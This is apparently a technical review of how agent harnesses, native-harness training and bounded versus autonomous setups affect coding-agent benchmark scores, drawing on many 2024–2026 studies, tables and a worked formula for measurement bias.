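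An earlier version of the study concluded that "a vendor's own harness on its own model buys no score advantage", according to *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026), an article in the technology publication VentureBeat. That conclusion was based on DeepSeek's harness running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks, while the other harnesses solved between 19 and 23. The later runs with Opus 5.5 support a weaker conclusion, that any advantage is small on these tasks. Dickson also describes HarnessTax, a study from the University of California, Berkeley, that ran seven models in Claude Code, Codex and Pi and also found that the choice of harness changed pass rates by only a few points.

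METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half of the time. Critics had suspected that METR's general-purpose harnesses understate time horizons. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. It resampled the results many times to see how often each developer's harness would come out ahead. Claude Code beat a simple loop called ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, essentially a tie. Codex beat Triframe, a harness in which several copies of the model propose and rate each action, in only 14.5%. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed its result.

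METR had not optimised either of its general harnesses, ReAct and Triframe, for a particular model family. But preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, and the test compared each model's native harness with the general harness that seemed to suit that model better.

Some of the gaps above are also no larger than the gaps between harnesses that are not native to the model. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three third-party harnesses on 50 tasks. For a given model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses. Token use varied far more, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, an open-source agent. Some of that difference may come from how each harness counts tokens. Arjmandi withdrew the cost figures in his first version after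 finding that his software had counted cached tokens twice for one harness.

### Tests that the native harness wins

Other comparisons show large leads for developers' own harnesses. Ramp, a company that sells software to businesses, tested models in their native harnesses and in a generic one with only a command line. The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) reproduces the scores of the three models that lost the most in the generic harness and the three that lost the least. The last column of the table is a general capability score from the company Artificial Analysis.

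| Model | Native harness | Command line only | Change | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 | 21 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 | 42 |
| Grok 4.7 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 | 35 |
| Muse Wonder | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 | 41 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 | 52 |

The analysis covers 13 models. Because the table includes both extremes, the seven models not in it must have lost between 0.8 and 9.0 points each. Twelve of the 13 models therefore did better in their native harness, and the average lead was between 2.5 and 6.9 points. This is stronger evidence that models do better in their native harnesses than the post's title suggests.

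micjm's own point is that stronger models lose less. A straight line through the 13 models supports this weakly: the capability index accounts for 30% of the variation in the losses, and p = 0.051. But GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index, and one lost 9.8 points while the other lost 0.8. The developer may matter more than the strength of the model. Both OpenAI models in the table lost heavily and neither Anthropic model did.

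Results from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, fit that pattern. In its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT models consistently scored higher in Codex than in Terminus 2, which gives the model only a command line. The gap was 4% for GPT-5.4 and 25% for GPT-5. Claude models in Terminus 2 roughly matched Anthropic's published scores. Opus 4.5 scored 51.4% in Terminus 2, compared with a published 51.6%, and Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, compared with a published 53.4%. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of 77 everyday digital tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32.5% of the tasks in Codex, 22.1% in Goose, 20.8% in Pi and 13.0% in Qwen Code.

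These results are hard to reconcile with those of Li and colleagues, in which GPT-6 Astra did better in Pi than in Codex on all three benchmarks. The choice of comparison harness may explain the difference. OpenAI's Codex models were trained to edit with apply_patch, and a harness with only a command line lacks that kind of tool, whereas Pi has its own editing tool. But this doesn't explain why Pi was 12 points worse than Codex in *EverydayBench*, and nobody has tested it directly. The studies also used different GPT models and kinds of work.

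A model can also score higher in its developer's harness because the other harness fails. *TestEvo-Bench* (2026) measures how well agents write tests to accompany a code change. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 77.5% in Claude Code and 66.1% in SWE-agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.5% in Gemini CLI, Google's own harness, and 68.6% in SWE-agent. In SWE-agent, 14.1% of the Claude runs and 10.1% of the Gemini runs ended in a harness failure, which is enough to account for the gaps of 11.4 and 8.9 points. Some of the failures may come from formats the models had not practised, which would be harness fit in the sense used here, and others may be ordinary integration bugs.

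### Running other developers' models in a native harness

Two of the studies have enough data to separate q from f, at least roughly. Liu and Han ran other developers' models in Claude Code, and Li and colleagues did the same in DeepSeek Harness. If training has fitted a model to its native harness, that harness's lead over other harnesses should be larger with that model than with other developers' models. The table shows these leads, calculated from the published scores. For DeepSeek Harness, the lead is measured against the average score of OpenHands, Pi and openJiuwen.

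| Native harness and its model | Compared with | Lead with its own model | Average lead with other models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | mini-SWE-agent, SWE-bench Verified | +2.0 | −0.5 | +2.5 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenCode, SWE-bench Verified | +1.8 | +3.5 | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Three harnesses, TUA-Bench | −7.0 | −1.8 | −5.2 |
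| DeepSeek Harness, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Three harnesses, ALE-CLI | −9.0 | −6.0 | −2.9 |
| DeepSeek Harness, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Three harnesses, Terminal-Bench 4 | +3.7 | −1.2 | +4.9 |

(The differences are from unrounded figures.) If the fit were real, the last column should be positive in all five rows, but it is positive in only two. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored lowest in DeepSeek Harness on two benchmarks. It scored highest there on the third, but solved only 6 of the 63 tasks, compared with 2 to 5 in the other three harnesses. Much of the difference in the OpenCode row comes from one Qwen model that did badly in that harness. Every figure has an error of several points, so a fit of 3 or 4 points could be present in all five rows without showing. A fit of 20 or 30 points, as in some of the small-model experiments, would almost certainly have shown up.

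### How a native harness can lose when the fit is real

Claude Code and Codex are built for people who check on the agent's work, but benchmarks run them without a user. METR's researcher noticed that GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, such as committing its changes to git, which is useful only when a user can reply. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once made a four-step plan, discovered at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. The researcher suggested that the model may be reluctant to reopen items it has ticked off a list.

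The harness that users install may also differ from the one in which the model trained. Liu and Han cite a finding that popular harnesses ship more than two releases a day, so a harness may change after a model's training ends. The version of DeepSeek Harness that Li and colleagues tested was a release candidate for 0.1.1. A test may also use a different model from the one trained for the harness. OpenAI trained GPT-5-Codex specifically for coding in Codex, but METR tested plain GPT-5 so that it could compare Codex directly with Triframe. The researcher thinks it plausible that GPT-5-Codex uses Codex much better, though he doubts that its time horizon would more than double.

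Connecting a product to a benchmark takes additional software, and the quality of that software can affect the score. Liu and Han point to *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), a test of agent harnesses on coding tasks, in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. METR's researcher described his own connections to Claude Code and Codex as unpolished and expected moderate gains from improving them. If outside evaluators connect native harnesses less carefully than they connect their own, the native harnesses' lead will look smaller than it is.

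The alternative harness may be better, with what Mu and colleagues call a ceiling high enough to outweigh the mismatch. *Claw-SWE-Bench* offers a possible example, since Hermes Agent, a third-party harness, had the highest average pass rate with all three models tested. By contrast, Liu and Han found no harness that led consistently.

A good fit between model and harness may also have benefits other than a higher solve rate, such as faster runs and lower cost. In Arjmandi's tests, Opus 4.8 finished in a median of 392 seconds in Anthropic's software, with about half as many tool calls as in deepagents, where it took 596 seconds. GPT-5.5 took 280 seconds in OpenAI's software and 420 in deepagents. Per solved task, deepagents cost an estimated 1.3 to 1.6 times as much with Opus and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5. The Opus estimate is shaky because 58 runs on the Anthropic account left no record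 of their token use, and the missing spending is large enough to reverse which harness was cheaper. Liu and Han found no comparable saving with Opus 5.5. Its cost on the 45 hard tasks differed by only 8% between the cheapest and most expensive of three harnesses.

### Large interactions behind small averages

A harness with a small average lead can still win or lose by a lot on particular models or tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4, OpenHands beat Pi by 27.0 points with Claude Opus 5 and lost to it by 11.1 with GPT-6 Astra. OpenHands' average lead is only 7.9 points, but the interaction, the difference between its leads with the two models, is 38.1 points.

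On the other two benchmarks, the gap between OpenHands and Pi averages less than one point across all five models, but for single models it ranges from −8.9 to +9.3 points. Some of that spread is noise, and some has little to do with the models' habits. On Terminal-Bench 4, for example, provider errors cut off at least one response in 25 of Kimi's 62 runs in Pi, and Li and colleagues scored such failures like any others.

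Liu and Han found an interaction between model and harness and identified its cause. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the pool of 447 tasks. The model often writes very long responses, and when one reaches the length limit, Claude Code asks the model to continue but OpenCode does not. This ended 34 of the model's OpenCode runs, 33 of which failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger pool, so even for one model the effect changed with task difficulty.

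Arjmandi's average for Opus 4.8 combines two opposite results. On the 61 tasks from codebases, Anthropic's software trailed deepagents by 9.0 points, and on the 19 contest problems it led by 23.7. Weighted by the number of tasks, they nearly cancel:

(61/80) × (−9.0) + (19/80) × 23.7 ≈ −1.2

The native harness would have led if contest problems had made up more than about 28% of the pool instead of 24%. Random relabelling of the tasks produced a split this large with probability 0.003. However, Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the results and presents it as a pattern for others to test. GPT-5.5 had no such split. It solved every contest problem in both harnesses and scored 1.6 points higher on the rest in its native harness.

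### What tests of finished models leave open

None of these researchers varied a model's training, so they cannot tell whether training causes a model's lead in its native harness. Codex might lead with a GPT model because the model practised in it, because OpenAI's engineers adjusted its prompts to the finished model, or because Codex is good software that would help any model. The calculation with other developers' models can rule out the last explanation but cannot separate the first two. The experiments that do vary training used much smaller models. The missing comparison is between frontier checkpoints whose training differs only in the time spent in the native harness, and only the developers could produce those checkpoints.

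A lead near zero is just as ambiguous. The developer might have done little training in the harness it ships, or trained the model in so many harnesses that it handles any of them well, as the model trained in three harnesses did in *OpenForgeRL*. Strong models may also adapt quickly to tools that their instructions describe. Any of these would make harness fit a minor problem for comparisons between autonomous harnesses. But the model could also fit its native harness well while that harness is otherwise weaker, so that the two effects cancel out. The fit would then still distort a comparison that runs the model in another harness.

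The test also covers only switches between harnesses that let the model choose its next action and see the result, as Claude Code, Codex, OpenHands, Pi and mini-SWE-agent all do. A Claude model that loses 2 points when switched between two of these harnesses could lose far more, or nothing, in a fixed workflow that asks for a complete patch in one response.

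## Does agentic training favour autonomous arms over bounded ones?

A short argument suggests that a frontier model loses more in a workflow or a single call than in an unfamiliar loop, and that fixed-model comparisons therefore overstate what autonomy adds:

1. Recent models get much of their training in long loops with tools.
2. Part of the skill they gain there works only in that setting.
3. An autonomous arm resembles that setting more than a bounded arm does.

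If all three premises hold, the shared checkpoint is better prepared for the autonomous arm, and the measured advantage of autonomy is too large.

"Too large" needs a standard. If the standard is the gap under matched training, Y(A, A) − Y(B, B), then the error in the fixed-model gap of a checkpoint with training history t is

tilt = [Y(B, B) − Y(B, t)] − [Y(A, A) − Y(A, t)]

The first bracket is the bounded arm's shortfall, meaning the points it would gain from a checkpoint trained for it, and the second is the autonomous arm's. In the invented example, the loop-trained checkpoint has a tilt of 6 − 0 = +6. Real checkpoints have mixed histories and can fall short in both arms. One that fell 6 points short in the workflow and 9 short in an unfamiliar loop would have a tilt of 6 − 9 = −3, and the comparison would understate the autonomous arm's relative performance. Evidence of a shortfall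 in the bounded arm therefore doesn't establish that the comparison favours autonomy, because the autonomous arm's shortfall may be larger.

### How much of the training happens in loops

The first premise is plausible for coding models. OpenAI trained GPT-5-Codex on everything from long agentic tasks to short interactive sessions, and recommends it only for agentic and interactive coding. A single call that demands a finished patch falls outside that recommendation. Open projects have a similar focus. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a version of SWE-bench in several programming languages, also released 4,723 repair tasks for reinforcement learning, with the stated purpose of training fully autonomous agents.

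But no major developer publishes how it divides its training, and the same models are also trained to chat and to solve hard problems in one long response. Models have kept improving at solving problems this way. OpenAI rates its models on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces, using the Elo scale on which the site ranks human contestants. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 2463 without tools and 2622 with them, while the earlier o3-mini scored 2073 without tools. The newer model's 390-point lead without tools is more than twice the 159 points it gains from using them.

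A model trained extensively in agent loops can still have had enough single-answer training to do well in a bounded arm.

### Whether the skill stays in the loop

Some trained skill is clearly specific to a harness. The fine-tuned checkpoints in *Orchard* did at least 25 points better in their own harness, and the invented fields that Ronacher found in Pi's edit calls suggest that frontier models pick up harness-specific habits too. In recent strong models, the effect on scores is often small. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode on 642 repair tasks. Scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for the weaker model Inkling. The first two solved about 96% of the tasks in every harness, which leaves little room for a difference, but GLM-5.3 also varied little on the 51 hardest tasks, solving 43, 44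 and 44. Inkling solved between 21 and 32.

These tests can't detect the skills that matter most to the argument. Practice in a loop may teach habits that work in any loop, such as reading a file before editing it, using an error message to try again, and judging when the work is done. A model keeps these habits when it moves from Pi to OpenCode, so its score barely changes, but a bounded arm gives it little chance to use them. Only a comparison that includes a bounded arm could show how much these habits affect the results.

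Other skills, such as reading code and writing a correct fix, are useful in both settings. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) reports that training in a fixed pipeline made later agent training more stable and efficient. This is transfer from the bounded setting to the autonomous one. How much agentic training favours autonomous arms depends on how much of it carries over to bounded ones.

### Which arm looks more like the training

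The third premise is the weakest, because "autonomous" covers both the harness a model knows best and harnesses it can barely operate. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* shows how much this matters. The model solved 39% of 477 SWE-bench Verified tasks in Agentless, the fixed workflow built by Xia and colleagues, and 61% in an internal tool harness that OpenAI designed for repeated editing and debugging, so autonomy seems to add 22 points.

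*Multi-SWE-bench* ran o3-mini on the full 500 tasks in a modified version of the Agentless pipeline and in two open-source agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. The model solved 46.4% of the tasks in the pipeline, 28.6% in SWE-agent and 20.4% in OpenHands. Here autonomy seems to lower the score by about 18 points in SWE-agent and 26 in OpenHands.

The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI's 61% comes from a slightly different pre-release checkpoint and its two arms had different numbers of attempts per task. OpenAI also doesn't disclose whether o3-mini had trained in the internal harness. Still, those details probably can't explain the gap of about 40 points between the two autonomous scores, 61% and 20.4%. A researcher with only the open-source agents would have had a comparison that favoured the bounded arm, the opposite of the bias the argument describes.

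DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained mainly to reason at length and then give one answer, did even worse in an unfamiliar loop. It solved 42.2% of the same tasks in the pipeline, 26.0% in OpenHands and 2.0% in SWE-agent. Since the model could fix many of these bugs in the pipeline, its low SWE-agent score is probably not due to poor coding ability, but to trouble using the harness or a fault in the harness that affected this model.

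The premise looks better supported for current models in their developers' own harnesses. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of coding work other than bug repair, found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did notably better in Codex and Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent. In their native harnesses, the models also explored, searched and ran code about 1.5 to 2 times as much. Training in the native harness would produce this pattern, but so could a native system prompt that encourages exploration. The native advantage is also not general, since Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra did slightly better outside Codex.

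### What each bounded arm takes away

Bounded arms differ in how they depart from a loop, so a loop-trained model has a different adjustment to make in each.

**The single call.** A model with loop training has learned to look things up before it writes and to run its code before it finishes. In a single call it has to work from what the prompt contains, and its first answer is final. Much of the resulting loss doesn't come from training. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) found that real tools were necessary on MedAgentBench, which tests work with medical records, and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Training can't let a model look up a record it has no access to, so Y(B, B) is also low, and the gap on such tasks is a real effect of the design. Across all the benchmarks in that study, hand-written single prompts averaged 0.56 correct, the same as a ReAct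 agent.

Single calls can perform well when ordinary code checks their output. *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to improve constraint models, which are formal problem descriptions that a solver program works on. One call improved 64 of 150 test instances. Five independent calls improved 101 when software validated each candidate with the agent's own tools and kept the best. Given the same number of candidates, the agent's cycle of diagnosis and repair had no clear advantage. Agentic training therefore probably doesn't strongly favour the autonomous arm on this task, unless autonomy itself hurts performance there and the training advantage offsets the harm.

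The effort that goes into the bounded arm also matters. *Putting It All into Context* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) put nearly a whole repository into one prompt for Gemini-1.5-Pro. Simple changes to the prompt, such as having the model restate the relevant code before fixing it, helped raise its score on SWE-bench Verified from 9% to 32%. The full method, which also writes eight patches and uses tests to pick one, reached 38%, while carefully tuned agent harnesses with the same model reached 32%. A comparison using only the first prompt would have shown a 23-point advantage for agents, and readers could easily have attributed it to the model's training or to autonomy when the cause was a poor prompt.

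Researchers can remove some of these differences by matching what the arms receive. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests whether models can predict the course of training runs. A single call had an average error of 0.152 and an agent 0.118, but the agent could also see the results of related runs. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) matched its arms more closely, giving DeepSeek V4 Pro the same objective, starting information, checklist and limit of 50 test inputs in both, and published a table of what still differed. Such matching equalises information and instructions but not how much the model practised each way of working during training, so any advantage from that practice remains.

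In a fixed workflow, the model can't choose what to read next, starts each step from a fresh prompt, and often gets no error message when an edit fails. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 300 recent repair tasks in one fixed workflow, Agentless, and two agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 17.7% of the tasks in each agent and 11.3% in Agentless. Only 68% of its Agentless patches applied cleanly, compared with about 84% in the agents. For the other three models, 83 to 92% of Agentless patches applied cleanly.

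If Claude's patches had applied as often as they did in the agents, and had been right at the same rate, it would have solved about 14%:

(11.3 / 68) × 84.3 ≈ 14.0

That would close a little over two-fifths of the gap. Claude was probably familiar with the format, since Agentless asks for an old snippet and a new one, much like the pair of strings that Anthropic's text editor takes. In a loop, though, the tool returns an error when the old text doesn't match and the model tries again, whereas Agentless took one sample and didn't retry. Claude may therefore have been used to correcting an edit after an error, which the workflow didn't allow. The paper doesn't examine why the patches failed, so this is a guess, but it would be easy to test by adding one retry, which wouldn't make the workflow autonomous. In Harness-Bench, a benchmark that Li and colleagues cite, breaking the required output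 format was the largest class of failure.

**The plan that awaits approval.** OpenAI's advice on plans may be less direct evidence for the argument than it first appears. *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* tells developers who adapt their harnesses to remove all prompting for "an upfront plan, preambles, or other status updates", because such prompting may make the model stop abruptly before the work is complete. (Preambles are short messages announcing what the model is about to do.) The guide to GPT-5-Codex has a similar warning about preambles, which that model doesn't write.

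However, the warning applies to runs that are supposed to continue. In Codex, a message without a tool call ends the turn, so a model that sends its plan as a message may stop before doing the work. An approval arm needs the model to stop there. If anything, the advice is a reason to expect worse results from an autonomous arm whose instructions ask for a plan first.

An arm in which the model must wait for approval conflicts with its habit of continuing until the code works. In its published prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI asks for "working code, not just a plan", encourages the model to make reasonable assumptions rather than ask questions, and tells it to end every run with an edit or an explicit statement of what blocked it. An experimenter who adds "write a plan and wait" to that prompt gives the model conflicting instructions. If the harness then fails to restart the run after approval,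 the experiment counts the missing patch as a failure of planning.

There are also reasons to expect little trouble. OpenAI trained GPT-5-Codex to produce high-quality plans, and the newer prompt makes an exception for users who ask for a plan. The advice is also partly out of date, because further down the same page OpenAI restricts it to models before GPT-5.3-Codex and says developers can prompt the newer ones for updates. OpenAI gives no figures for how often runs stopped early. None of the studies that run pipelines beside agents includes an approval arm, so the size of any shortfall in such an arm is unknown.

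### Fixed pipelines and agents since 2024

In 2024 the bounded arm often beat the autonomous one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reported that GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks in Agentless, then the best open-source harness for it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists GPT-4o at 38.8% in Agentless and 23.2% in SWE-agent. Other groups extended the Agentless pipeline, and *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) classes these systems separately, as having fixed execution and no agent. OpenAI still used Agentless as its standard setting when it released o3-mini in early 2025.

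These results predate most of the agentic training that the argument is about. The best later evidence is in *Multi-SWE-bench*, which ran nine models from 2024 and early 2025 in all three harnesses. Its pipeline is Agentless without the step that selects among candidate patches. The table shows seven of the models on the 500 Python tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Fixed pipeline | SWE-agent | OpenHands | Better agent minus pipeline |
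|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 18.8% | 25.6% | −10.6 |
| o1 | 48.2% | 28.8% | 16.0% | −19.4 |
| o3-mini | 46.4% | 28.6% | 20.4% | −17.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.0% | 4.2% | 27.8% | −13.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 2.0% | 26.0% | −16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.4% | 24.8% | 39.0% | −3.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44.6% | 45.8% | 52.2% | +7.6 |

The other two models, from Qwen and Doubao, also did better in the pipeline, by 14 to 18 points. The one exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic announced together with Claude Code. It gained 2.2 points over its predecessor in the pipeline, 13.2 in OpenHands and 21.0 in SWE-agent. Neither agent is Anthropic's own, so the larger gains there are what one would expect if training had taught Claude to work in loops generally.

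The agents did not gain on the pipeline with every developer's models. From GPT-4o to o3-mini, they fell further behind. On SWE-bench-Live, however, the better agent trailed Agentless by 1.7 points with GPT-4o and led it by 4.3 with GPT-4.1, though both differences are close to the sampling error for 300 tasks.

The task also matters. *Multi-SWE-bench* has another 1,632 tasks in seven other languages, and in all seven, both Claude models did better in at least one agent than in the pipeline. With the same weights, Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore seems to do worse with autonomy in Python and better with it in the other seven languages. Xia and colleagues developed Agentless on Python repositories, and adapting it to other languages may have weakened it.

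The repair comparison seems to be missing for 2026 models. Newer benchmarks have largely switched to testing agents. *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, for example, runs its models in Claude Code, Codex and mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.6 Sol is a current model, but its results on constraint models cover a different kind of work and involve single calls instead of a staged pipeline. The gap grew from one version of Claude to another in early 2025, but it is unclear whether it has kept growing.

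### Why a growing gap would not prove a tilt

Stronger models may simply make better use of autonomy. Suppose a model repairs a bug with probability p on each attempt. A single call then succeeds with probability p, while a loop that lets the model recognise a failed repair and try up to three times succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)³.

| Success per attempt | Single call | Loop with three tries | Gap |
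|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 10% | 27% | 17 points |
| p = 0.3 | 30% | 66% | 36 points |
| p = 0.8 | 80% | 99% | 19 points |

The gap doubles as the model improves from 10% to 30% and then shrinks, although nothing in the calculation favours either arm's training. The true figures would be smaller, because real attempts are not independent and models don't always notice their mistakes. But the gap under matched training would follow the same curve, and the tilt would be zero throughout.

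The pipeline may also have a limit that better models can't exceed. All seven models in the table score between 36% and 48% in it, while their scores in OpenHands range from 16% to 52%. Part of that limit is specific to this pipeline, since Jiang and colleagues got 50.8% from Gemini-2.5-Pro without an agent, using a design that tested and selected patches, which the pipeline in the table did not do. Developers have also kept improving agent harnesses, while the pipeline's design dates from 2024. Better models, the pipeline's limit and improved harnesses would each widen the gap between agent and pipeline scores without any contribution from harness fit.

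None of these studies measures the tilt directly. They all test finished checkpoints, so they supply Y(A, t) and Y(B, t) only for the training history t the developer chose, and Y(B, B) is missing. No published experiment seems to have tested loop-trained and bounded-trained checkpoints in both arms with equal amounts of training. *Kimi-Dev* comes closest, having trained a model in a pipeline and then adapted it to agents.

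### When the tilt should be large, absent or reversed

Without a direct measurement, the two shortfalls can still suggest which way a given comparison leans.

The tilt towards autonomy should be large when four conditions hold: the checkpoint has had long reinforcement learning in one harness, the autonomous arm is that harness or a close copy, the bounded arm requires an unfamiliar output with no second try, and a well-trained workflow could handle the task. If the last condition fails, Y(B, B) is low and the gap is genuine. A comparison of a Codex model in Codex with the same model in a workflow that a researcher wrote for the experiment meets the first three conditions, and probably meets the fourth on short, self-contained repairs.

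The tilt is likely to be near zero if the developer trained the model on many formats, including single answers, and each step of the bounded arm looks like an ordinary chat question or reasoning problem. The same is likely if the bounded arm keeps the model's usual tools, edit format and error messages and fixes only the order of the steps. In both cases the bounded arm's shortfall is small. The tilt can also vanish when the two arms are equally unfamiliar to the model, but then both scores are too low.

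The comparison should instead favour bounded arms when a model trained mostly on chat or single-answer tasks runs in a third-party agent loop, as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did in 2025. The same should hold for small models that can't keep to a tool-calling protocol and for checkpoints trained in a fixed pipeline.

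## Would a base model give a fairer test?

If post-training causes the tilt towards loops, a researcher could try to avoid it by running both arms on a base model, a checkpoint from before post-training that has learned only to continue text. Nobody has rewarded it for finishing a job in Codex or for writing a whole patch in one response, so it should have no trained preference between the arms. The gap Y(A, 0) − Y(B, 0), where 0 stands for no post-training, would then reflect only the arrangements. The test also requires no further training.

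### Setting up a base model as an agent

A base model that receives the issue about rule L060 may respond with a second issue or a maintainer's reply, because either could plausibly continue the text. For this reason, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) judged it infeasible to run base models on whole agent tasks in *APTBench*. Instead, they turned successful transcripts into about 6,000 multiple-choice and completion questions, each preceded by worked examples, usually three.

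A year later, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), a group with several of the same members, did run whole tasks. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, they adapted SWE-agent, OpenHands and two other harnesses so that each run forms one long document for the model to continue. At each step, the model writes some reasoning and then a command between XML tags, and the harness runs the command and appends the output. To establish the pattern, the researchers copy the first three steps from a post-trained model's run on the same task. If the base model tries to submit before editing anything, or keeps repeating a command, the harness adds one hint and lets the model continue.

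With this help, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base solved 34.2% of SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent and 39.2% in OpenHands, so a base model can work in a loop. But its score depends heavily on how the researchers set up the loop. In one test, they changed only the document's format and ran SWE-agent on 100 tasks, with three attempts at each.

| Format of the document | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base |
|---|---|---|
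| JSON | 4.3% | 14.7% |
| Markdown (plain text with simple headings) | 21.7% | 30.7% |
| XML | 27.0% | 38.0% |
| Markdown with XML tags | 33.0% | 42.0% |

The mixed format resembles the structured text and shell logs common in pretraining data, and Qin and colleagues suggest this makes it natural for a base model to continue. Pretraining therefore also seems to create format preferences. If Qwen's model solved 20% of these tasks in a single call (an invented figure), autonomy would appear to lower its solve rate by 16 points with the JSON format and raise it by 13 points with the mixed one.

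The copied opening steps also affect the scores. Without them, Qwen's model solved 24.0% of the tasks. One step raised that to 27.7%, and three raised it to 33.0%. MiMo's model went from 28.0% to 42.0%. Post-trained models wrote these steps, so including them in the prompt reintroduces the effects of agentic training. The steps can also show the model the repository's layout or a relevant file, which a single call would lack unless the researcher added it. Qin and colleagues checked that the steps did not give away the fix, and stopped at three because longer openings began to include parts of the correct patch.

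They also tried a second set of openings, written by a different model, and no score changed by more than 3 points. This suggests that it matters little which agent writes the openings, but both sets demonstrate a loop. A bounded arm would need its own examples, such as a few issues with their finished patches, and there is no obvious way to decide how many of those equal three steps of a transcript. A researcher could reasonably improve the examples for each arm until the scores stop rising and report the whole range of results, but the gap between the arms would then also depend on how well the researcher had done this for each one.

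Base models also differ in which harness suits them. Compared with its score in SWE-agent, Qwen3.5-9B-Base scored 11.1 points higher in OpenHands, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base scored 3.4 points lower, and MiMo-V2.5-Base scored about the same. The researchers had adapted both harnesses in the same way and used the same settings for every model. These interactions between model and harness exist before any post-training, but they are modest next to the differences in ability, since the six models ranked similarly in the two harnesses (rank correlation 0.89).

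### Agent transcripts in pretraining data

The case for base models also assumes that pretraining contains no agent training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary pretraining data contain almost no agent interactions, so the assumption is nearly true. But a base model still isn't neutral. It may be better prepared for a single call than for a loop, because its training text probably includes many finished patches and discussions of bugs but few records of a program answering one command after another.

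Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and post-training. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but from text chosen for a purpose. Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA list Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-5, Kimi-Dev and Composer 2 among the coding models with such a stage.

A model can get a lot of agent training before post-training begins, as NVIDIA's recipe for its Nemotron models shows. In one run, about 10% of the 500 billion tokens came from agent transcripts. The collection has more than a million transcripts, with 30 million tool calls, from more than ten harnesses, including Codex, Claude Code, OpenHands and SWE-agent. Each transcript keeps its harness's instructions and tool definitions. A checkpoint from the end of this stage has therefore been trained to write Codex's and Claude Code's tool calls before any post-training.

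This practice still affects scores after supervised fine-tuning. Singhal and colleagues mid-trained one Nemotron model with the transcripts and another without them, then gave both the same 100 billion tokens of fine-tuning. The first solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified and the second 60.5%. On Terminal-Bench, whose scores were noisier, they scored 25.1% and 18.5%. Smaller studies also found gains. *Youtu-LLM* (2025), which describes a lightweight model, reports a gain of more than 6% on SWE-bench Verified from agentic mid-training, measured after models with and without it received the same brief fine-tuning. In *SynthTools* (2025), Qwen base models mid-trained on another model's tool-use transcripts consistently outscored the original base models on tests of tool use.

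Qin and colleagues tracked the change across checkpoints from all five pretraining stages of an internal model with 30 billion weights. The second stage added question-and-answer and instruction-following text but no agent transcripts. By the end of that stage, 97.1% of the model's tool calls were valid, up from 79.8% a stage earlier, but it solved only 10.2% of SWE-bench Verified. The third stage added agent transcripts, and the model then solved 27.3%. The share of runs that produced a usable patch rose from 36.3% to 63.9%. The third stage also lengthened the training context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, which may explain part of the improvement.

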